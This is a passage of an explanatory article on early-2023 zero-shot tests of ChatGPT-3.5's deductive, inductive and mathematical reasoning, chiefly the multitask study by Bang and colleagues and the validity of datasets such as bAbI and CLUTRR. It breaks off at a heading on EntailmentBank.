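# Zero-shot tests of ChatGPT's deductive, inductive and mathematical reasoning

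## ChatGPT in early 2023 and the kinds of reasoning it was tested on

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions. In the first months of 2023, several research teams outside OpenAI tested how well it could reason. They asked it questions from existing test collections, without showing it any solved examples, and counted the right answers. The questions called for deduction, induction or mathematics, and the teams compared the results.

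ChatGPT-3.5 refers to the first public version of ChatGPT, named after the GPT-3.5 series of models it came from. Papers from early 2023 mostly use just "ChatGPT". OpenAI has since used the same name for newer models, so scores from that period describe one early version and are weak evidence of what the chatbot can do today.

### The model and its first outside testers

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described how it trained ChatGPT, starting from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. According to AIwire (2022), OpenAI described the GPT-3.5 series as trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. It mixed in material from InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions. Next, trainers ranked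 alternative replies to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores replies roughly as the trainers would, and adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its replies scored higher. This last stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

OpenAI acknowledged that the reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth to check replies against. It also reported that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. A reasoning test that marks these refusals as wrong therefore measures caution as well as reasoning.

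Outsiders knew only the outline of how ChatGPT was built. AIwire reported that it was based on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, but OpenAI's post does not confirm this. *GPT-3.5, GPT-4, or BARD?* (López Espejel, Ettifouri and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team at the French company Novelis, describes ChatGPT-3.5 as built on top of InstructGPT, while OpenAI called the two models siblings. This uncertainty doesn't invalidate a test, but it makes it hard to attribute a good or bad score to anything in the training.

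The launch post also contained no benchmark results, so readers could not compare ChatGPT's scores on standard tests with those of other models. OpenAI offered the chatbot free of charge as a research preview and asked users to report problems. Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave the missing results as the reason for their study, *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*. Users were sharing both impressive answers and elementary blunders, and nobody could tell from these anecdotes what the chatbot did reliably. In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started from a similar gap, since nobody yet knew whether a single chatbot could handle many different language tasks without training specific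 to each.

Until 1 March 2023, people could reach ChatGPT-3.5 only through its web page, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023). It had no application programming interface (API), which allows one program to have another carry out a task for it, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023) explained. With an API, a researcher can send thousands of questions to a model automatically. Bang and colleagues give the lack of one as the reason their samples were small. They also saw an advantage in using the web page, since anyone could repeat the test by typing in the same questions.

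OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described the model offered through the API as the same one ChatGPT used, and announced regular updates to it. Developers could choose a fixed version, but OpenAI guaranteed support for the first of these only until the start of June. "ChatGPT" in a paper from 2023 may therefore mean any of several versions, so scores should be reported with a date. Bang and colleagues tested the version of 15 December 2022.

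### Questions without solved examples

A dataset is a collection of questions with their answers. The answer counted as correct is the reference answer, which the papers call the "gold" answer. One item that Bang and colleagues used gives the facts that the earth is a kind of planet and that it is in the Milky Way, then asks which object is a planet in the Milky Way. The reference answer is "Earth". Accuracy is the share of questions for which the reply agrees with the reference answer. Because a chatbot tends to reply in whole sentences, somebody has to decide whether each reply agrees.

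The terms for how much help the model gets come from the paper on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, distinguished four settings:

- In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on examples of the task, typically thousands of them, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.
- In few-shot testing they leave the weights alone and place some solved examples in the prompt, ahead of the real question. For GPT-3 that usually meant between 10 and 100.
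- One-shot testing uses a single solved example.
- Zero-shot testing uses none. The model receives an instruction in ordinary language and then the question.

Zero-shot testing suits a chatbot because most people don't include solved examples with their questions. Brown and colleagues thought that in some cases it came closest to how people receive tasks. It also prevents the model from relying on accidental patterns in the examples. But they warned that the setting can be "unfairly hard". For example, someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know which columns to include, even if they know a lot about athletics.

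Reasoning questions raise the same difficulty, probably more sharply. A solved example of an induction question would show that a best guess is expected. Without one, the model has to infer from the wording alone whether to guess or to reply that the facts are insufficient. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT usually guessed what a user meant when ideally it would have asked, and that it could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. A zero-shot score therefore depends on both how well the model reasons and how it interprets the request.

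A zero-shot test gives the model no solved examples, but the tester can still add instructions to the question. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers appended "Let's think step by step", which prompts a model to write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer. A zero-shot test can also use a plain prompt, which is the dataset question as it stands, or a guided prompt, which adds an instruction such as to make a reasonable inference. Two zero-shot scores on the same dataset can therefore come from quite different prompts.

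"Zero-shot" also doesn't mean that the question was absent from the model's training data. Test collections are on the web, and language models are trained on text gathered there. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a model in their tests worked out a task afresh or recognised a pattern from its training. They found that test material in the training data, which they called contamination, had a minimal effect on most of GPT-3's scores, and they withheld or flagged the results it might have inflated.

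### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction is drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. In an example from López Espejel and colleagues, the premises are that the ground gets wet if it rains and that it is raining, and the conclusion is that the ground is wet.

Induction is inferring a general rule, or a further case, from observed cases. In the example from Huang and Chang, every winged creature we have seen so far was a bird, so a new winged creature is probably a bird too. The conclusion can be false even if all the observations are accurate, since the new creature could be a bat.

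Abduction is choosing the explanation that best accounts for the observations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), a person comes into the kitchen in the morning, finds a used plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, but that explanation is much more contrived.

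These definitions sort inferences by how firmly the premises support the conclusion. Another pair of definitions sorts them by direction: deduction runs from the general to the particular ("top-down"), and induction from the particular to the general ("bottom-up"). Bang and colleagues use both approaches, as do López Espejel and colleagues. The two often agree, but not always. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 96 per cent of Flemish college students know both Dutch and French, and someone concludes that Louise, a Flemish college student, knows both. The argument runs from a general statement to a particular person, but it is inductive because Louise may belong to the other 4 per cent. Sorting test questions by direction alone would misclassify it as deductive, so the first approach is safer for judging a dataset.

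Any comparison of deductive and inductive reasoning has to account for a difference in how certain the reference answers are. The premises of a truly deductive question guarantee the answer, and no further fact can change that while the premises stand, so it is a mistake to reply that the facts don't settle the matter. The same reply to an inductive question is, strictly speaking, correct, because the reference answer is only the most likely one and a further fact could overturn it, as seeing fur would overturn a guess that an animal is a bird. A cautious model will therefore lose marks on induction that it would not lose on deduction, even if it handles both equally well.

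The border between induction and abduction is less settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, induction appeals only to observed frequencies or statistics, while abduction also appeals to what would explain them. By that standard, some textbook examples belong in the other category. López Espejel and colleagues illustrate induction with a person who reacts badly every time they eat shrimps and concludes that they have a shrimp allergy. But the allergy explains the reactions, so the example could just as well illustrate abduction. Language-processing researchers also disagree about the distinction. *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (2023), a survey of the field, treats the two as overlapping ways of explaining the world that differ in how general the explanation is. This dispute does not affect the comparison of deduction with induction,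 since both sides agree on what deduction is, but it makes a ranking of induction against abduction less reliable.

### Why mathematics has a category of its own

On the received view of mathematical method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, mathematicians aim to prove their claims by deriving them logically from axioms, the statements taken as the starting point. This makes mathematics deductive, and deduction does not require formal notation. The entry gives an example in plain English: every even number above 2 is composite (divisible by a smaller number other than 1), and 1058 is an even number above 2, so 1058 is composite. Surveys of language models also treat mathematics as deductive. Huang and Chang cite work on mathematical word problems as an example of research on deductive reasoning, and *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns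 as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024) describes deduction as the predominant kind of reasoning in theorem proving.

Solving a mathematical test question can be classed as deductive reasoning. A question that gives an equation and asks for the value of x has one answer, which follows necessarily from what the question states, however the solver finds it. There is a reasonable objection to classing mathematics in general as deductive. The mathematician George Pólya observed that mathematics in the making looks like an experimental, inductive science, in which people try cases, notice patterns and guess at theorems before they can prove any. The usual reply separates how people discover a result from how they justify it.

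Bang and colleagues listed mathematics separately from deduction, grouping it with reasoning about time and space under the heading "non-textual semantic reasoning". They noted that users often shared examples of ChatGPT's errors in this kind of reasoning. López Espejel and colleagues adopted the heading, although they had remarked a few paragraphs earlier that deduction is common in mathematics. The label fits poorly, because the model receives these questions as text, like all the others.

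Treating mathematics as a separate category from deduction has some merit. A mathematics question can require knowledge of notation and methods, and a long calculation in which one slip spoils the result, so a wrong answer need not be a failure of inference. Bang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Frieder and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT often understood a mathematical question but still failed to solve it. The drawback of the separate category is that "deduction" in these studies covers mostly short inferences from a few sentences of everyday English, which is narrower than the word suggests. It would be wrong to call a model good at deduction in general if it did well on these inferences but badly on mathematics.

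### The two findings and the steps behind them

Bang and colleagues reported that ChatGPT-3.5 was better at deduction than at induction. They also reported that it was weak at mathematics.

Another study appeared to contradict the second finding almost immediately. Qin and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 20 datasets and found that it did well at arithmetic reasoning. Both teams may be right, because "mathematics" covers everything from arithmetic word problems to graduate-level proofs, and a score on one part of that range is a poor guide to performance on another.

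The choice of questions is the first step at which a finding about ChatGPT's reasoning can go wrong. It affects construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A dataset labelled "inductive" may contain questions that people solve by deduction, or that mainly test whether the reader can keep track of a family tree. Questions may also be contaminated, meaning that the model saw them during training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned in *GPTEval*, a survey of studies of ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, that outsiders could not tell whether this had happened with public test questions.

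Mao and colleagues noted that different prompts can produce disparate results, and the asymmetry between deduction and induction suggests that the wording could matter more for one than for the other. Whoever then marks the replies has to decide how to treat a refusal, or a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning. With a few dozen questions of each kind, a handful of lucky answers can open or close a gap between categories. A pooled average, which divides all correct answers by all questions, gives more weight to whichever category has more questions.

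The results may also be hard to repeat. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT was sensitive to "attempting the same prompt multiple times", so a single run may not be typical, and a later team may be testing a different version without knowing it. Repeating a study also requires knowing exactly what the first team did, and López Espejel and colleagues complained that Bang and colleagues had given too little detail about their prompts and procedure. Even if a test is done well, one or two datasets are a small sample of everything that people call induction, so the results may not hold for inductive reasoning as a whole.

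## What the multitask study by Bang and colleagues did and found

Bang and colleagues put their study online on 8 February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT's release. A revised version appeared that November in the proceedings of IJCNLP-AACL, a language-processing conference held in Bali. Besides testing ChatGPT-3.5's reasoning, the team had it summarise texts, translate, hold conversations, check claims about COVID-19 and draw flags.

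### Design and comparison with other models

The team listed 23 datasets and sorted them into eight tasks: summarisation, machine translation, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), question answering, misinformation detection, image generation and two kinds of dialogue. All the reasoning tests fall under question answering. The paper also reports scores for mathematics questions and a set of questions about time that are not on the list, so the real total is slightly higher.

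The team entered 30 to 200 questions per task through the chat page and ran each test once. They used 30 questions from most of the reasoning datasets, a tiny fraction of those available. HotpotQA, for example, has 7,405 test questions, each of which requires more than one piece of information to answer.

Bang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with the best published results of earlier zero-shot models and of models fine-tuned for each task. They reported that ChatGPT beat the zero-shot models on 9 of 13 datasets and the fine-tuned models on 4.

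Both counts are less impressive than they sound. The 13 "datasets" are rows in a results table, drawn from only eight datasets. Four rows are one sentiment dataset in four languages, and three are different measures of the same set of conversations. One of the nine wins, on summarising news articles, was by a score of 35.29 to 35.27.

In the February version, the four tests on which ChatGPT beat fine-tuned models were EntailmentBank (science questions), Pep-3k (judging whether an event is plausible), a set of scientific claims about COVID-19, and the hard questions from StepGame (working out where things are in relation to each other). On StepGame, ChatGPT answered 7 of 30 questions correctly, or 23.3 per cent, against 22.5 per cent for the fine-tuned model, so one more wrong answer would have reversed the result. The fine-tuned models' scores came from complete test sets, while ChatGPT's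 came from small samples.

The scores also depend on how the team counted refusals. On a set of 50 social and political claims about COVID-19, ChatGPT often declined to say whether a claim was true. The team left those cases out and reported 22 correct out of 30, or 73 per cent. If they had counted the refusals as wrong, the score would have been 44 per cent. In the induction tests, by contrast, they marked ChatGPT wrong when it replied that the facts didn't specify the answer.

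On CLUTRR, one of the two induction datasets, ChatGPT answered 43.3 per cent of the questions correctly. The best earlier zero-shot result was 28.6 per cent, and a fine-tuned model had reached 95 per cent. So ChatGPT did poorly on these questions, but probably better than any other model people could use without training it on the task.

### The reasoning scores

To test reasoning, the team used about 600 questions from 15 datasets and divided them into ten categories. They tried to choose datasets that each needed mainly one kind of reasoning. They read the replies themselves to decide which were correct, and also looked at the explanations.

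| Category | Dataset | What a question asks for | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | EntailmentBank | The answer to a science question, given relevant facts | 28/30 |
| Deductive | bAbI task 15 | What an animal is afraid of, given what its species fears | 28/30 |
| Inductive | CLUTRR | How two people in a short story are related | 13/30 |
| Inductive | bAbI task 16 | An animal's colour, given the colour of another of its species | 20/30 |
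| Abductive | αNLI | The more plausible of two explanations | 26/30 |
| Mathematical | Mathematics problems | The solution | 13/30 |
| Temporal | TimeDial | How long events last or how they relate in time | 26/30 |
| Spatial | SpartQA, basic | How objects in a described scene are arranged | 20/32 |
| Spatial | SpartQA, hard | The same, with several kinds of spatial reasoning | 8/32 |
| Spatial | StepGame, basic | Where one thing is relative to another, from one stated relation | 19/30 |
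| Spatial | StepGame, hard | The same, from a chain of nine relations | 7/30 |
| Spatial | StepGame, cardinal | One relation, in words such as "above" or "left" | 17/20 |
| Spatial | StepGame, diagonal | One relation, such as "lower left" | 11/20 |
| Spatial | StepGame, clock | One relation, given as a position on a clock face | 5/20 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, such as where a business restaurant is likely to be | 27/30 |
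| Commonsense | PIQA | The sensible way to do a physical task | 25/30 |
| Commonsense | Pep-3k | Whether an event, such as a knife chopping a rock, is plausible | 28/30 |
| Causal | E-CARE | The correct cause or effect | 24/30 |
| Multi-hop | HotpotQA | An answer that combines two pieces of information | 8/30 |
| Analogical | Letter-string analogies | How to complete a pattern of letters by analogy | 30/30 |

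The two bAbI scores are for a guided prompt. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT got 19 of the deductive questions right and none of the inductive ones. The mathematics score is uncertain because the paper's text gives 7 out of 30 and its table gives 13.

In the first four rows, ChatGPT answered 56 of 60 deductive questions correctly and 33 of 60 inductive ones. It did better on deduction in both pairs of datasets, the simple bAbI puzzles and the pair the team called "advanced", EntailmentBank and CLUTRR. ChatGPT did nearly as well on abduction as on deduction, even though abduction, like induction, requires going beyond what the facts guarantee. But the abductive questions offered two explanations to choose from, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right and had no reason to reply that it couldn't tell.

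Bang and colleagues called ChatGPT a "lazy reasoner" that struggles more with induction. By "lazy" they meant that it often failed to make inferences it was able to make. Given one swan of unknown colour and another that is yellow, it usually replied that the colour was not specified. On CLUTRR it often asked for more information.

The word "lazy" fits ChatGPT-3.5's replies on the spatial tests better than its reply to the inductive swan question, which was strictly correct. On the hard StepGame questions, ChatGPT replied about 43 per cent of the time that the description didn't specify the relation. This was a mistake, because the relation follows from the description through a chain of nine steps. ChatGPT therefore gave this kind of answer both when caution was reasonable and when it had failed to work something out, and a low score on induction could reflect both.

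On CLUTRR, too, some errors were wrong answers rather than refusals. One story says that Jason took his grandson Donald fishing and that Russell has a brother called Donald. Asked how Russell is related to Jason, ChatGPT answered that Russell is Jason's brother, but he is Jason's grandson. The team noticed that ChatGPT mixed up sons and grandsons but could tell daughters from granddaughters. It gave 13 correct answers in total, which is too few to confirm this pattern.

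The spatial results also suggest that the deduction score covers only a narrow range of deduction. If G is at Y's six o'clock, then Y must be above G, which is as strict a deduction as any in the two deductive datasets. ChatGPT answered that Y was to the right of G. It got only 5 of 20 such clock questions right, and 11 of 20 with diagonal directions, but 17 of 20 when the question used words like "above". Counting the basic and hard StepGame questions as deduction would lower the deductive score from 93 to 68 per cent, which is still higher than the inductive score of 55 per cent, but by much less.

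The letter-string analogies fit the definition of induction, because a solver has to see what changed in an example and apply the same change to a new case. Bang and colleagues put them in a separate category, so ChatGPT's score of 30 out of 30 did not count towards its inductive result. If they had pooled the analogies with the two inductive datasets, ChatGPT would have scored 63 out of 90, or 70 per cent. The size of the gap between deduction and induction, and perhaps even its direction, therefore depends on how the datasets are labelled.

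The team also found that ChatGPT was good at commonsense questions, and attributed this to the amount of knowledge it had stored in training. They considered its score of 87 per cent on questions about time promising, since two earlier models, Chinchilla and Gopher, had scored 69 and 51 per cent. They were not surprised that it did poorly at mathematics and on HotpotQA, where it failed most questions even though each needed only two steps.

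Bang and colleagues found that ChatGPT averaged 63.41 per cent across the ten categories (64.33 in the February version), and they concluded that it was an "unreliable reasoner". "Unreliable" describes the spread of scores better than it describes the average, because a user who knew only that ChatGPT was right about two times in three would expect far too much of it on some tasks and too little on others. The verdict does not carry over to later models. GPT-4 did better in most of the reasoning categories when the team tested it in October 2023.

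### Tests in other languages

All the reasoning questions were in English. The word "multilingual" in the study's title refers to separate tests of sentiment analysis, language identification and translation. Those tests show how well ChatGPT-3.5 handled other languages, but not whether it was better at deduction than induction in any of them.

The team grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. English makes up about 46 per cent of it, Chinese and French nearly 5 per cent each, and Indonesian and Korean less than 1 per cent each. Javanese, a language of Indonesia, has some 68 million speakers but a share of 0.002 per cent. Buginese, also from Indonesia, has about 5 million speakers and a share that rounds to zero.

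The team tested sentiment analysis and language identification on 50 sentences in each of four languages from NusaX, a dataset that has the same sentences in English, Indonesian and ten regional languages of Indonesia.

| Language | Correct sentiment | Correct name of the language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 100% |
| Indonesian | 80% | 100% |
| Javanese | 78% | 0% |
| Buginese | 56% | 12% |

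With 50 sentences, each one is worth two percentage points. The difference between English and Javanese is therefore three sentences, which is too few to conclude anything from. The fall to 56 per cent in Buginese is 14 sentences, and much more likely to be real. (Another table in the same paper gives Indonesian as 90 per cent, which would put it ahead of English.)

ChatGPT never identified Javanese text as Javanese, but it judged the sentiment of Javanese text almost as well as that of English text. Bang and colleagues concluded that it could understand a language without being able to name it. Sentiment analysis is a weak test of understanding, though, because a few familiar words can be enough to tell praise from complaint. A model could do well at it and still be unable to follow the premises of an argument in the same language.

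The team also gave both ChatGPT and the earlier model InstructGPT a sentence in Buginese. ChatGPT sometimes said that it didn't recognise the language, while InstructGPT identified it as Koyukon Athabascan, an indigenous language of Alaska. The team preferred the admission of ignorance and credited it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, though the same tendency lowered ChatGPT's scores on induction.

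ChatGPT translated into English better than out of it. The team scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how much a translation's letters and words overlap with those of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. For eight widely used languages, ChatGPT scored 58.64 into English and 51.12 out of English. For four languages with little text on the web, the scores were 27.75 and 21.57.

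Native speakers also checked translations between English and six other languages, with 30 sentences for each. Translations from English into Chinese and Korean were much worse than those into French or Indonesian, but the gap was smaller for translations into English. The team attributed this to ChatGPT reading languages in non-Latin scripts better than it writes them. With only two such languages in the comparison, the effect of script is hard to separate from the other differences between Chinese or Korean and French.

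In the Javanese examples printed in the paper, all five of ChatGPT's first attempts are in Indonesian. When the team asked it to check its translation against the English sentence, it sometimes moved closer to Javanese. The native speakers judged that this second step generally improved the translations in all six languages. Overlap scores on another 50 sentences were less clear. ChatGPT's revised translations into Marathi, an Indian language, matched the reference text slightly less well than its first attempts, but came closer to the original meaning when the team translated them back into English.

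### Drawing flags

ChatGPT-3.5 could not process or produce images, so Bang and colleagues tested it on pictures by having it write SVG, a format that describes a drawing in code that a web browser can display. They asked it to describe the flags of 50 countries from different continents and then write the code for each one. They checked each drawing for missing parts and for errors in layout, colour, and shape or size. If they found any, they told ChatGPT about one type of error and asked it to revise the image, up to twice.

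ChatGPT drew two of the 50 flags (4 per cent) without errors on its first attempt, both of them simple designs such as Nigeria's. By the third turn, 12 flags (24 per cent) were free of errors. Many of the others also improved. About a third of the flags had fewer errors after each correction. The procedure limited the final figure, since two corrections that each addressed one type of error could hardly repair a flag with three types.

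The step-by-step method shows where things went wrong. ChatGPT correctly described the Mexican flag as three vertical bands in green, white and red, but then wrote code that drew the bands horizontally, so the error was in the code rather than in recall. But the later scores partly reflect help from the human tester, who looked at each image and said what was wrong with it. The test measured recall, coding and response to correction, all through text, and never required ChatGPT to reason about a picture.

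### A wider test of languages

Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *ChatGPT Beyond English* that four languages, with 50 sentences in each, are a weak basis for a claim about multilingual ability. They had the advantage of starting on 1 March, the day OpenAI opened the API. By 5 April they had collected answers on seven tasks in 37 languages, often with a thousand or more questions per language. They cleared the conversation before each question so that earlier ones couldn't influence the reply.

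Two of the seven tasks involve reasoning. In natural language inference, the closest of the seven to deduction, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other task, the model answers multiple-choice commonsense questions. Both datasets were originally in English and have translations into the other languages, so every language had the same questions.

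Lai and colleagues also varied the language of the instructions. In one run ChatGPT received the question in, for example, Hindi with an English explanation of the task, and in another both were in Hindi. They produced the non-English instructions with Google Translate. The percentages of correct answers for some of the languages were:

| Language | Inference, English instructions | Inference, own-language instructions | Commonsense, English instructions | Commonsense, own-language instructions |
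|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.2 | 70.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Spanish | 65.8 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 62.5 |
| Chinese | 58.2 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 42.5 |
| Arabic | 55.3 | 22.3 | 49.4 | 47.3 |
| Hindi | 48.8 | 5.6 | 41.1 | 38.6 |
| Urdu | 43.7 | 6.3 | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| Swahili | 50.3 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 46.6 |

ChatGPT did best in English on both tasks, and the drop in other languages was large. Poor translations of the questions can explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it. On the same inference test, a fine-tuned model fell from 92.4 per cent in English to 82.9 in Urdu, while ChatGPT fell from 70.2 to 43.7. The fine-tuned model had been trained on translated examples, which may have helped it handle odd wording.

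Weak reasoning alone can't explain the lowest scores, such as 5.6 per cent in Hindi, because picking one of the three inference labels at random would be right about a third of the time. Lai and colleagues used fixed rules to extract a label from each reply, and ChatGPT may have answered in a form that the rules didn't recognise, or misunderstood a machine-translated instruction. With English instructions, it scored 48.8 per cent on the same Hindi questions.

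On the commonsense questions, ChatGPT did better in Spanish and Swahili when the instructions were in the same language rather than in English. The amount of web text in a language did not fully determine its scores, since ChatGPT did better on inference in Swahili than in Urdu, which has a larger share of that text. Lai and colleagues noted that other teams had found instructions in the local language to work as well as English or better, and suggested that the results might differ because the teams tested different versions of ChatGPT.

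None of their seven tasks tested induction, so even this much larger study leaves open whether ChatGPT-3.5 was also better at deduction than induction in languages other than English. It does suggest that anyone testing this should try giving the instructions in more than one language, or they may mistake a failure to understand the task for a failure to reason.

Newer models seem to lose much less accuracy when the language changes. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a Claude model and a GPT model answered mathematics and reading questions in 43 languages. Their accuracy varied only modestly between languages, and they scored no lower on machine-translated questions than on the original human translations. The result may not hold for longer tasks. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was tested as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, in English and three other languages. It scored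 on average about 8 to 9 points lower in the other languages, and allowing it more reasoning closed little of the gap.

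## Choosing test questions that need deduction or induction

A fair comparison of deduction and induction needs two sets of questions that differ in little besides the kind of reasoning they require. Bang and colleagues took their questions from existing datasets, using EntailmentBank and bAbI task 15 for deduction, and CLUTRR and bAbI task 16 for induction. Nobody built these datasets to compare the two kinds of reasoning in a chatbot.

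Test questions have construct validity if scores on them support claims about the ability being tested, here deduction or induction. The idea comes from psychology, where testers assess traits, such as personality, that they can't measure directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. One practical check is to list everything a reader needs to answer a single question.

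### The two bAbI tasks

Weston, Bordes and colleagues presented bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) as a set of 20 tasks, each a kind of simple puzzle for programs that learn to read. They generated the puzzles by simulating a small world and meant each task to test one skill. They named task 15 "basic deduction" and task 16 "basic induction", but said that a full analysis of induction and deduction was beyond the scope of their work.

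In the task 15 item that Bang and colleagues print, four short sentences each state what a species fears, and four each give the species of a named animal. Winona is a sheep, sheep are afraid of mice, and the question is what Winona is afraid of. The solver has to pick out the two relevant sentences and apply a general rule to a particular animal. This is deduction if "sheep are afraid of mice" means that all sheep are, but in everyday English the sentence allows exceptions.

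The fears in these puzzles are often absurd, so knowing about real animals doesn't help. This is useful in a reasoning test, but it means the model has to accept implausible premises. López Espejel and colleagues gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which wolves and mice are afraid of each other. GPT-4 did not conclude that Gertrude, a wolf, was afraid of mice. It wrongly described the premises as contradictory and cited the fact that wolves are predators. An error like this has more to do with accepting a premise than with applying a rule.

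The question in the task 16 item is what colour Bernhard is. Bernhard is a swan, and the only other swan, Brian, is yellow. The reference answer is "yellow". The item gives no rule about swans, so the solver has to infer one from a single case or reason directly from one swan to the other.

Whether one case can support such a conclusion depends on how much the property varies. One measurement of the melting point of pure copper is a good guide to the next sample because samples hardly differ, whereas dogs vary so much in colour that one brown dog is a poor guide to the next. The item gives no information about how much swans vary in colour, but it does show that colour can vary within a species, since one of its two lions, Julius, is yellow and the other, Lily, is green. "Yellow" is still the best guess if a reader has to name a colour, but a careful reader could reasonably decline to name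 one, as ChatGPT-3.5 did.

The programs that Weston and colleagues had in mind did not face this problem, because each task came with 1,000 training questions and their answers. From these, a program could learn that the expected answer in task 16 is the colour of another animal of the same species. Their best program needed only 100 training questions to reach 95 per cent on that task. A zero-shot test has no training examples. This matters less on task 15, where the puzzle states the rule, so zero-shot testing makes the inductive task harder for a reason that has little to do with induction.

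The two tasks also differ in how many facts a solver has to combine. Task 15 takes two, and task 16 takes three (Bernhard is a swan, Brian is a swan, and Brian is yellow). Weston and colleagues tested a memory network, a program that answers by looking up stored sentences. When it could look up only two sentences, it scored 74 per cent on task 15 and 27 per cent on task 16. A version that could look up more scored 73 per cent on task 15 and 100 per cent on task 16. The limit on lookups therefore caused the low score on task 16, which could be mistaken for a weakness at induction if seen without the second set of results.

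ChatGPT can also answer a task 16 question correctly without using the cases in the puzzle. López Espejel and colleagues describe a question in which Brian is a green frog and Lily is a frog of unknown colour. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered "green", but explained that frogs are typically green. The question about the yellow swan is a better test, because general knowledge would suggest white.

### CLUTRR

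A CLUTRR question is a short story about a family, followed by two names. The solver has to work out how the two people are related. In one example from Bang and colleagues, Jason goes to the beach with his wife Gabrielle and to the zoo with his daughter Alma. The question is who Alma is to Gabrielle, and the reference answer is "daughter".

To create the stories in *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a program generates a random family tree and picks the relation to ask about. It then works backwards through a fixed list of rules to find facts that together imply this relation. Crowd workers wrote short narratives around such facts, and the program joins these narratives into longer stories.

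Sinha and colleagues call the task inductive because models have to infer general rules from examples during training. They modelled it on inductive logic programming, a field in which programs find general rules that account for given facts. They trained their models on 5,000 stories of each length, with answers. Except for those based on BERT, an earlier language model, the models that read the stories started with no knowledge of English, so they had to learn rules such as "a mother's father is a grandfather" from the stories alone. The test stories then required the models to combine these rules in new ways.

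ChatGPT-3.5 received no training stories in the zero-shot test, but it had already learned what "grandfather" means from a vast amount of text. If it knows the rules, it only has to read the story and apply them, which is deduction. The CLUTRR paper supports this argument well. Sinha and colleagues describe their rules as deterministic, and they choose the facts in each story so that these "can prove the target relation". They also gave the puzzles to people. Experts with unlimited time solved every one, and they presumably already knew what a grandfather is. Crowd workers, who worked faster, got 85 per cent right on stories with two relations but only 41 per cent on stories with six, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in keeping track of a long chain.

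One reply is that the answers don't strictly follow from the stories. If Alma is Jason's daughter and Gabrielle is Jason's wife, Gabrielle could be Alma's stepmother. But CLUTRR's rules always count a spouse's child as one's own. Sinha and colleagues told crowd workers, for example, that if Vincent is Tim's son and Martha is Tim's wife, then Martha is Vincent's mother. They acknowledged that the dataset oversimplifies kinship. A trained model can learn this convention from the examples, while ChatGPT had to guess it. When Bang and colleagues told ChatGPT in another story that Jason had a wife called Gabrielle and a daughter called Alma, it answered that Alma was Gabrielle's stepdaughter. They classed this as a hallucination, an invented claim, because the story didn't mention step-relations, although it didn't say that Gabrielle was Alma's mother either.

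The reply shows that some CLUTRR questions are not pure deduction. That doesn't make them inductive, at least in the sense of inferring something from observed cases, because the story contains no other families to generalise from. To answer "daughter", the solver has to assume from background knowledge that the family is of the most common kind. ChatGPT probably acquired this knowledge, and the meanings of the family words, by induction from its training text. But the same is true of everything else it knows, including the science it can use on EntailmentBank, so counting this as induction would make every test a test of induction.

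A more serious possibility is that ChatGPT-3.5 had learned some of the rules badly. A tester can check this by asking about each rule separately, for example what a grandson's brother is to the grandfather. If a model passes this test but still fails on the stories, it has trouble reading them or chaining the relations. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of control whenever a benchmark depends on knowledge it isn't meant to measure.

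Reading was a large part of the difficulty for the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. In one test, a program that received the family relations directly answered every question correctly, while the best text-reading program got 67 per cent. In another experiment, when training and testing used the same set of phrasings, the text-reading programs became competitive with the program that received the relations directly. A low score on CLUTRR can therefore mean that a model misread the story, even if it would have reasoned correctly from the facts.

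### EntailmentBank

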